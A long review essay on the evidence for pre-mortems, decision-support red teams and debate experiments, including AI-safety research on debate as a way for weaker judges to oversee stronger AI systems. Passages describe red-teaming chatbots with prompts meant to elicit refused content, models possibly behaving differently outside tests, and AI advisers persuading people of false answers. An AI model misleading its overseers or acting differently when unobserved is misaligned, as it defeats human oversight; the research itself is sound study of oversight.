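Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The researchers thought it worked both by having people treat failure as certain and by focusing them on reasons for failure. But if listing only cons lowered confidence no more than listing pros and cons, the focus on failure can't have contributed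 much by itself, and the certainty probably did more.

The students then wrote solutions to the problems, and their confidence rose again. It rose most in the pre-mortem group, perhaps partly because that group's confidence had fallen furthest. The recovery was justified if the solutions would have worked, but the students didn't carry out any of them. An organisation that ends every pre-mortem with a list of fixes could likewise be reassured before it has fixed anything.

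*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, used a much smaller task. Fifty-three students were given a university email that reported a possible security breach and allowed them five days to change their passwords. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence, rated from 0 to 100, fell more in the pre-mortem group than in either of the others, by 0.81 standard deviations, which is a large margin for a study of this kind.

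None of the groups did ordinary brainstorming, although the poster presents this as research on group brainstorming. The experiment therefore can't show whether the pre-mortem works better than asking people to criticise the plan. Keysor and colleagues also conclude that the technique improved idea generation, but they report results only for confidence and for how well students felt they understood the plan. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in a group. With about 21 students in each condition, the experiment was likely to detect only a large difference.

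Pre-mortems may lower confidence without uncovering real flaws. In research on hindsight, Fischhoff and Beyth found that people tend to see an event as more probable once they are told it happened. They called this "creeping determinism" and suggested that it comes from the effort to make sense of the past, which brings out the facts that fit a coherent explanation. In a pre-mortem, people make the same effort to explain an event that hasn't happened. If explaining a failure makes it seem more likely, confidence will fall in sound plans as well as flawed ones, even when the reasons people give are poor.

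The number of reasons a facilitator asks for may matter too. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing before a real exam. The effect on their judgments depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. Klein's instruction to write down every reason could therefore make failure seem less likely when the plan is simple or the team knows little about it.

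### Whether the reasons are sound

The closest thing to a test of whether pre-mortems find real flaws compared them with brainstorming. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins describes, randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which unforeseen problems had occurred. Senior faculty scored the teams' lists without knowing which technique each team had used.

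Pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the rare and damaging problems that the original project had missed. This last result is valuable because it depends on what happened as well as on the panel's judgment. However, the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, all working on one case in which something had gone wrong. The experiment could show that pre-mortems help teams find real problems, but not how many serious-sounding risks they would raise about a sound plan.

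The cadet experiment went further by letting people carry out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), researchers at Michigan Technological University gave 48 student cadets (52 in another account) six unfamiliar field challenges to complete in small teams. Each team used a short version of the pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often, made significantly fewer errors and took no longer overall.

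Errors on a course are far better evidence than confidence ratings, and each team was compared with its own results under its usual method. But there were probably only about a dozen teams. The cadets also saw within minutes whether a plan worked, and they carried it out themselves, so a person who had imagined a particular mistake could watch for it. Analysts who pass a report to someone else can't do that.

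Researchers at the same university later compared the pre-mortem with asking people for the worst case. Among 72 people evaluating their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team might find a wider range by using both, but neither experiment tested which reasons were right.

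Organisations have kept some records of pre-mortems, but mostly of how many risks people raise. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. It concluded that the technique had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks.

An experiment with language models gives a reason to doubt that the factors people name in advance are the ones that matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast 15 events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, about 30 times each. They then identified the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. Another model had tried to predict those questions beforehand, using 11 prompts,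 including a pre-mortem. Its predictions overlapped with the actual disagreements less than a random shuffle would have. For Frontier, it predicted a question about cash and borrowing, while one of the actual disagreements was over a standard bankruptcy-risk score.

This is only indirect evidence about people. The researchers pooled all 11 prompts, so the result doesn't isolate the pre-mortem's effect. The predicting model saw only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. Disagreement between forecasts also isn't the same as a real cause of failure.

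### Blaming the weather

The largest experiments looked at what people do with their reasons. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people recruited online in total. In the studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves health goals. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. The researchers paid participants according to their results in every task except the health goals.

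Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined that the outcome was bad and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined success (the researchers call this a "preparade"), imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

People who did the pre-mortem were less confident, especially compared with those who had imagined success. But they were more likely to give reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

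Gandhi and colleagues call the choice of reasons a self-serving bias. This is persuasive for the health goals and anagrams, because someone who misses an exercise target, for example, usually could have done something about it. For basketball predictions, an outside cause may be the correct explanation, because the forecaster has no influence over the game. Outside causes can also be useful to know in real projects. A builder who names bad weather as the cause of an imagined delay can add two weeks to the schedule.

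The lack of extra action is harder to dismiss. If the basketball study divided its participants evenly among its three conditions, each had about 310 people, which gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. It would probably have detected a large effect on action. Still, these people worked alone on tasks that few of them probably cared much about, and no manager was responsible for using their reasons, as the project manager is in the last step of Klein's procedure.

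A study of real teams suggests that people can name causes of failure within their control in a pre-mortem and still not make the changes that require giving something up. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams through year-long projects to build a video game. In pre-mortems early in the year, the teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Most of the reasons concerned the teams' own work, including poor communication and games with too many levels or branching paths. Yet few teams made their games simpler. The study had no comparison teams, and some teams may have been right to keep their ambitions.

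In government, the worry is the opposite, that a pre-mortem will change the plan too much. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute, warn that participants may water down or delay a strategy in a futile effort to remove all risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little upside. They also fear leaks to the press or Congress, so they have run pre-mortems in a trusted group without a written record. That may make officials more candid, but it leaves nothing to compare with later events.

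### When lower confidence is an improvement

As with the analyst and her ten claims, a drop in confidence helps only people who began overconfident. The Brier score shows how overconfident they must have been. Suppose a share p of a certain kind of plan succeeds, and people give each plan a probability r of success. Their expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

where lower is better. A pre-mortem that changes only r leaves the first term alone, so it helps if it brings r closer to p. If confidence drops from 80% to 60%, the new figure is closer whenever fewer than 70% of such plans succeed. If 75% succeed, the pre-mortem has made the forecasts worse. A company that has finished hundreds of similar projects can look up p, but someone assessing a one-off strategy can't.

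Some evidence suggests that planners start out too confident. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, found that sales forecasts from over 6,000 American firms were biased and too precise, particularly in smaller firms, even though the firms had a financial incentive to be accurate. These averages make a general drop in confidence more likely to help than to harm, but a particular team can't tell from them whether its own plan is an exception.

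Officials rarely find out how overconfident they are. Friedman points out that important national security events are rare, that practitioners seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and that the most important judgments are often classified.

Researchers could learn more without waiting for rare events by planting a serious flaw in half of a set of plans and having teams run pre-mortems on all of them. If the exercise detects flaws, confidence should fall more for the flawed plans, and teams should name the planted flaws. Veinott's students all assessed a single plan, as did Keysor's, so neither experiment could make this comparison. Researchers could also add a pre-mortem to a panel like Bloom's, where they can eventually check forecasts against actual sales. Bloom and colleagues ran four randomised trials of ways to improve firms' forecasts, including training and stronger incentives,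 but none tested a pre-mortem.

Any such test should also include a quicker way of lowering confidence. Friedman's article reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. A pre-mortem takes a team much longer, so it is worth the extra time only if it finds specific flaws that the team can repair.

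## What record do red teams have when they challenge plans and analyses?

In a pre-mortem, the people who wrote a plan usually criticise it themselves. An organisation that doubts they can do this well may give the job to a separate group, called a decision-support red team. The evidence on these teams comes mostly from official reviews, handbooks and histories of particular disasters. Their writers generally think that red teams are valuable but often badly used, and they seldom had a way to check whether a team's objections were right. In two of the best-known cases, American officials listened to a red team that was wrong on points that later events settled, and Israeli officials ignored one that seems to have been right.

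### Attacking a system and challenging an argument

In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, the policy researcher Micah Zenko distinguishes decision-support red teaming from "vulnerability probe" red teaming, such as staged break-ins at a building or a computer network. After a hundred break-ins the testers have a track record, and a network's owner can't easily dispute a result when the testers can produce data they copied, such as the payroll.

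People who break into networks get good at it because they get frequent, clear feedback, so their success is not evidence that a red team can do well without it. They also need to find only one weakness, whereas someone reviewing an argument must find a weakness and judge whether it matters to the conclusion. A team that challenges an intelligence estimate has neither advantage. The analysts answer the objection, the team replies, and an official has to decide which side is right.

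*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, describes a Navy programme that began in the early 1970s and looks for ways an enemy could threaten American missile submarines. The programme focuses on what is physically and technically possible rather than on cultural or political differences, and the task force counts it as a success. In another programme, groups of about six young officers and engineers, working without classified information, designed devices to defeat American missile defences. Several of their devices worked in flight tests, but the task force could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence, which also depended on managers acting on the results.

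War games fall between the two kinds of red teaming, because the opponent is simulated and umpires decide who wins. In May 1942, the Japanese navy gamed its plan to attack Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set their rulings aside. Someone asked how the main carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, and got a vague answer. American carriers appeared there a month later. Many officers thought the plan underestimated the enemy but didn't say so.

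Most red teaming of AI systems resembles the break-ins. Testers write prompts meant to make a chatbot produce something it should refuse, then read what comes back. Deciding how dangerous a reply is takes judgment, but the testers can see the reply. A failed attack doesn't show whether the testers' prompts resemble what determined users will try, or whether the model behaves the same way outside a test, and a person reviewing the argument that a model is safe to release has to consider both.

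### What official reviews gathered

The Defense Science Board's chairman wrote in 2003 that the record of red teams in the US Department of Defense was "mixed at best". The board's task force had heard from people who ran red teams and drew on its members' experience of serving on them. It measured nothing, so its verdict is an opinion, but the opinion is credible because the members were recommending more red teams at the time.

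Most of the failures they listed concern a team's relationship with the organisation it criticises. A team that is too close may start guessing what its sponsor wants to hear, while one that is too distant becomes just another outside critic. Members also said the red teams they had served on rarely received a clear statement of their objective, and that the organisations most in need of red teams often have cultures hostile to them. On the broadest questions, such as how a whole organisation should change, they thought nobody could conclusively prove an answer beforehand and that success might stay unclear for years.

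One way around this problem is to judge a team by its influence. The US Air Force's red team counted itself successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase, but managers might have been wrong to make those changes. The task force similarly praised a 1998 commission on ballistic missiles, which studied the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat. The commission influenced the missile defence programme, but its best-known warning was about what countries such as North Korea could build within about five years of deciding to. That is hard to check when outsiders don't know whether or when a government has decided. The commission's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was also the Secretary of Defense to whom the task force reported.

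The task force added six historical cases, four successes and two failures, but they are weak evidence about red teams that challenge arguments. One success was a British test of radar jamming against a captured German air defence system, which is closer to a break-in than to a challenge to an argument. In another, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had his brother and an aide draft a rival reply to the Soviet leader, but both men believed in the reply they were arguing for. One of the failures is Pearl Harbor, where the complaint rests on a guess that a more thorough red team might have raised points the Japanese planners missed, such as the value of attacking the oil depots.

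Later military studies looked mainly at how to run red teams. In *MEF and MEB Red Teams*, Rega (2013), a Marine major who had spent three years on red teams, compared five ways of placing a red team in a military staff. He asked what conditions let a team's work reach the planners in time, and considered the rival explanation that only the commander's interest mattered. His study bears on whether staffs use red teams' objections, but he did not test whether the objections were correct. He also found no accepted standards for red teams, so lessons from one may not apply to another.

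*A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), from Australia, draws on lessons from exercises and feedback from participants. In one counter-terrorism series, experienced police and intelligence officers sat in one room and a more senior red team sat next door. The red team watched by video and sent in questions, so that its rank would not inhibit the officers. Kardos and Dexter call red teaming methods "extremely effective". To support the techniques' validity, they cite a handbook that Richards Heuer co-wrote, but the technique he devised, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), has done poorly in experiments.

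One of their exercises came closer to a test. Military and civilian responders practised dealing with an armed attacker on a military base, discussed their performance in a red-team session, and then ran the scenario again with changes. The second run gave them some feedback on the new procedures. But people often do better the second time they try something, so showing that the red-team session helped would have required a comparison group that repeated the scenario without it.

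The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) replaced a guide to independent red teams. Because separate teams take time and money, it recommends a "red team mindset", in which people apply quick techniques to their own work. Its opening chapters list benefits, such as uncovering hidden biases and flaws in logic, but don't measure any of them. They also argue that red teaming might have produced better analysis before the Iraq war, which nobody can check. Having people challenge their own work may be sensible for small decisions, but it gives up much of the independence that the Defense Science Board thought a red team needed.

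Zenko's article, written six months after his book on red teaming came out, reports impressions from dozens of interviews and from talks at companies, universities and military commands. Leaders told him they valued dissent, but he thought remarkably few encouraged it. He found them more willing to have a red team examine their operations than the assumptions behind those operations. Junior staff often told him they wished they could red team their own organisations, but when he followed up, they couldn't say they had. People who approach a speaker after a talk are not a representative sample, but their accounts fit the Defense Science Board's view that organisations find it hard to establish and sustain red teams.

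### Two responses to the surprise of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, American intelligence agencies had called major fighting unlikely in the immediate future, and Israeli intelligence had also misread the signs. Afterward, both governments considered giving someone the job of disagreeing.

*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the American attempt to make devil's advocacy part of intelligence analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies had to find a way to build an automatic challenge to the consensus into their analysis. In January 1974, his deputy, General Daniel Graham, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and liked the result enough to ask how to make the role permanent. Colby's staff spent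 most of that year on a proposal, based mainly on interviews with current and former intelligence managers.

Most of the managers opposed creating a devil's advocate. They thought that analysts could best settle disagreements among themselves while drafting, and that a person playing the role would drift towards extreme positions. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a devil's advocate's view when the agencies had no basis for thinking it correct. Policymakers do face that problem when a critic gives them no means of judging an objection, but they also face it when they receive a consensus that nobody has challenged. Some managers thought the role could be useful when the less likely outcome would be very serious for the United States. The staff noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were the least likely to have a real effect. The effort ended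 without a decision to create the role.

Israeli military intelligence created a review department in 1974 on the recommendation of the official inquiry into the 1973 war, according to the news magazine Al Majalla. Its job is to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, and Israelis often call it "Ipcha Mistabra", an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite appears to be true. Its head reports directly to the chief of military intelligence.

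### Team B

The United States tried an outside challenge in 1976. A board of presidential advisers thought the agencies' annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too optimistic, and George H. W. Bush, Colby's successor, agreed to let outsiders examine the same intelligence. Agency analysts became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B. Two of the outside panels studied missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence. The third, which became famous, studied Soviet strategic objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led it, and General Graham was a member.

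The organisers chose people for the third panel who were known to see the Soviet threat as greater than the agencies did, so the members believed their objections, as Nemeth recommends. They concluded that the agencies had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and that those leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA sent fairly junior analysts to a meeting with the panel's veterans to compare conclusions, and by several accounts the analysts performed badly. The estimate that followed took a darker view of Soviet aims than earlier ones, although people involved have disagreed about how much Team B affected it. The panel's conclusions soon leaked, and several members later took senior posts under President Reagan.

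Some of the claims made by Pipes's panel could eventually be checked. It thought that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had less than half that number. It also found no evidence that they had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that they might have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. Treating missing evidence as a sign of a threat makes the threat almost impossible to disprove, so the panel needed someone to challenge its own assumptions while it challenged those of the agencies.

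Team B's defenders reply that the agencies had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s, so outsiders had good reason to be suspicious. They also say that the panel's main subject was how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war, and that the Soviet military did plan to fight one. Critics answer that military plans don't show that the leaders expected to win. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. The overestimates began before Team B met, so the panel can't have caused all of them, but it pushed for higher estimates when the existing ones were already too high.

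### Warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing nearly 1,200 people and abducting 251. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 that the head of this review department had warned four times in the preceding weeks that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He challenged the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, arguing that Hamas saw Israel moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and saw its own rival, the Palestinian Authority, recovering.

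Others also gave warnings that year. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, lists several that reportedly reached Prime Minister Netanyahu before the autumn. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, quotes a warning from a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications.

| Date in 2023 | Who gave the warning | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| March to July | Military intelligence | Four warnings to Netanyahu, at least one of which mentioned Hamas but did not focus on Gaza |
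| July | Head of the Shin Bet security service | Told Netanyahu that "war is coming", partly because Iran and its allies saw Israel as weakened by internal divisions |
| 21 September | Head of the review department | First written note, sent to senior military and political decision-makers |
| 26 September | Head of the review department | Second written note, and a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment |
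| 27 September | Head of the review department | Argued the case at a weekly debate before the chief of military intelligence |
| Late September or early October | Sergeant "V" of Unit 8200 | E-mail to senior intelligence officers saying that a Hamas plan was no longer only on paper |

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* concludes that senior officials ignored the department head's two written assessments. On this reading, the department did its job, and the failure was in how others judged and used its objection. The department met several of the conditions the Defense Science Board recommended, including independence and direct access to a senior official, but it had shrunk to a handful of people, which may have reduced its influence.

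The warnings may deserve less credit. The reported account comes from a letter the department head wrote on 3 December, after the attack, though the September notes could confirm or contradict it. As reported, his argument concerned Hamas's motives and didn't describe a mass assault across the border. Officials who accepted it might have prepared for rocket fire, as in earlier rounds of fighting, and been almost as badly surprised. His job was also to contradict the prevailing assessment, so his colleagues may have taken his disagreement as routine.

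Sergeant V's treatment suggests that this was not the whole problem. V's warnings were sincere and concerned a particular plan, but a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me". V's low rank may have counted against them. The experiments on authentic dissent used participants of roughly equal standing, so they provide little evidence about whether a sincere sergeant can persuade a colonel.

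INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review from an Israeli security institute, describes a 2023 book whose authors had access to the department's internal documents. Two of the four cases that the department's former officials recount are surprises, the Arab Spring and an anti-ship missile that Hezbollah turned out to have in 2006. The authors argue that the department succeeds by creating competition over how to interpret intelligence, whether or not its assessments match reality. They also think its effectiveness depends heavily on how much the chief of military intelligence trusts the department's head.

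Competition could well sharpen analysts' reasoning, and a few reviewers can't be expected to predict every war. But the department could meet this standard even if its dissents were no more accurate than the assessments it criticised. Policymakers would then have no reason to change their minds when it objected.

### What the case histories leave out

Historians and investigators usually look for ignored warnings after a disaster. A large intelligence service produces many warnings, so they will often find one that fits. Nobody holds an inquiry when the review department predicts an attack and none comes, so we don't know how many of its warnings were false alarms.

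Successful warnings can disappear from the record too. Suppose Israeli commanders had believed the department head and sent more troops to the border, and Hamas had then called off the attack. His warning would have looked like a false alarm, and officials might have trusted him less the next time.

The histories also have no comparison group. Israel kept a permanent review department after 1973 and the United States did not, but we can't learn much about the department by comparing how often each country was surprised, because they faced different enemies and had different sources of information. We also can't rerun the 1976 exercise with a panel of optimists to see how much of Team B's influence came from its arguments and how much from its members' reputations.

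Agencies may already have a better record in their files. An agency with a standing review team could collect all of the team's dissents from a given period, including those that preceded no disaster, along with the assessments they disputed. People who don't know which side wrote each forecast could then score it against events. Many dissents would be too vague to score, and it would be useful to know how many. But this would show only whether the team was right more often than the analysts it criticised. To learn whether its reviews improved the analysts' conclusions, the agency would also need to have the team review a random half of its draft assessments and compare them with the other half. The experiments on devil's advocacy made comparisons of this kind, but with students and managers working on business problems instead of a professional team reviewing intelligence.

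## Can hearing both sides lead a less expert judge to the right answer?

When a review department and the analysts it criticises disagree, an official who knows less than either has to decide who is right. Debate experiments test this step on its own. A judge who lacks the information or skill of two advocates chooses between them, and the experimenters score the choice against the correct answer. In the best-known experiments, people who heard both sides did clearly better than people who heard one adviser or none. But the advocates in those experiments could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. On questions without such a text, judges have gained less from hearing both sides, and the evidence that they gain anything is weaker.

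### A judge who can't read the story

Most of this research comes from AI safety, where Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people supervise AI by judging debates between two equally capable systems. If opponents reliably expose false claims, training systems to win debates should push them towards making true ones. This assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

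In the first tests, hearing both sides didn't help people choose the right answer. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues collected arguments for a right and a wrong answer from people who knew a long text, then showed the arguments to people who had not read all of it. Adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either, as the group reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022).

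Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with skilled debaters and a judge who could keep the debate going. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers, the arguments, and whatever passages the debaters chose to quote. Software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew they were accurate. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no other evidence.

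After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop. The researchers scored judges by the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.25, while one who ends 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42.

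Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. The researchers also ran 96 sessions in which the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for a randomly assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. Judges were right in 74% of those sessions. When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, and the researchers detected no difference between the two.

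The average scores were much less impressive. Human debates averaged −0.89, the only condition to beat the −1 a judge could get by immediately answering 50%. Sessions with a lone human adviser averaged −1.24, although judges picked the right answer in three-quarters of them. The length penalty explains at most about 0.2 of that loss, so most of it came from judges who were confident and wrong.

The comparison was not clean, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the lone-adviser condition only in June, and the participants changed over that time. They also showed judges the right answer after every session, feedback that the official deciding about an intelligence dissent does not have.

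In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their human judges no feedback after initial training. They selected the judges by how well they explained their answers and agreed with one another, without checking whether they were right. The questions came from the same collection of stories, and language models did the arguing. Judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with debate. Earlier readers who had the full text were right 89% of the time, though Khan and colleagues had picked questions on which they would expect such readers to do better than that.

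Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. After reading a debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy. This experiment is the strongest evidence that people can judge opposing arguments well without learning whether their earlier judgments were right.

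### Why the comparison matters

A lone adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, wrong human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the advisers were wrong, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the others. Suppose instead that the adviser is right nine times in ten. The judge's expected accuracy becomes

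0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%

which is slightly better than the 84% they achieved with debate. The calculation is rough, because judges would trust a usually reliable adviser more, and the questions it got wrong would probably be hard ones. But it shows that a ten-point advantage for debate can disappear if the adviser is usually honest and competent. In Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who chatted with a single unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and than they had done unaided.

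The average also combines cases where the adviser is right with cases where it is wrong, which worry safety researchers most. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in sessions where the adviser, a language model, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The adviser chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. The judge, usually a weaker language model, was about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. When another copy of the adviser argued for the opposite answer, the judge did a bit worse on questions the adviser had got right and much better on those it had got wrong. An organisation choosing between these arrangements has to consider how often its experts are wrong and how serious their mistakes would be. Most people who use AI systems already rely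 on a lone adviser by default, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in that condition.

Debate has more trouble beating a judge who works alone than beating an adviser with an assigned side. Kenton and colleagues compared them on nine sets of questions, with only language models as judges. Debate beat the adviser on all nine. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, it also beat the judge alone, except when the judge was the weakest model. On questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge, debate gave a small gain or none over the judge alone. A judge as capable as the debaters did worse on these questions after reading a debate than when it answered alone.

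Every judge did best on the hidden-text questions when the researchers let it read the text, so someone with time to read the evidence should probably read it first. Debate is more useful when the material is too long or too technical for the person deciding.

### Contested claims and no hidden text

The science-fiction stories gave judges no reason to favour either answer before they heard the arguments, but real decision-makers usually already have an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed 121 factual claims about the disease that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the lone adviser, with reference sources it could cite.

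Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a lone adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference came mainly from people with mainstream views, who did much worse after hearing a lone adviser. In this group, 23% of adviser sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics improved under both methods, and the small gap between the methods could have been due to chance.

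Debate also improved the judges' probability estimates. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did with one adviser and only slightly worse than they did after a debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, dropped the private sources. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. They recruited 507 people as judges, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their subject. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The judges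 read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and each took part in only one session.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a lone adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. These results leave some doubt about the researchers' conclusion that debate helps people and a lone adviser doesn't. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the adviser group 80. Their final scores differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only 8 points above guessing. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts verified them.

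| Experiment with human judges | Before or without help | After one adviser with an assigned side | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Close to 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as advocate | Close to 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
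| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

In both recent experiments, people improved on their first answers after reading a debate. The gains were 7 and 16 points, whereas judges in Khan's experiment scored 28 points higher with a debate than with no help. Judges in the two recent experiments were still wrong on at least 30% of the questions. These results are useful evidence for debate on questions where judges have prior beliefs, but they don't justify treating the judge's verdict as settled.

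Carro and colleagues also tested groups. When they combined the votes of people who had separately read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked and 62% afterwards.

Results for AI judges are mixed. In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts, so debate had little to add. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested code and logic tasks and, according to Carro and colleagues' summary, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

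### When the better arguer is wrong

The main objection to debate is that a skilled advocate may be able to make a false answer more convincing to the judge than a true one. A lone AI adviser can persuade people of false answers.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to be always right, always wrong, or right half the time. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the chatbot argued against each student's answer to the last question. It persuaded the student in 82% of cases when it argued for the false answer and 76% when it argued for the true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Students were right 51% of the time before this conversation and 47% after it.

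These students learned the right answer after each question, which made them warier of a chatbot that kept getting things wrong. Even so, 61% accepted its last answer after four wrong ones. Without feedback, people could not tell a chatbot that had always been wrong from one that had always been right. The first persuaded them 48% of the time and the second 38%. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only when people were already very confident in their answers.

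Rahman's results are a little more hopeful about lone advisers. When a single confident adviser disagreed with a judge, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if the judge was wrong and 51% of the time if the judge was right. Correct advisers may have had a larger advantage in this study because advisers had to cite sources, though the questions and the people also differed.

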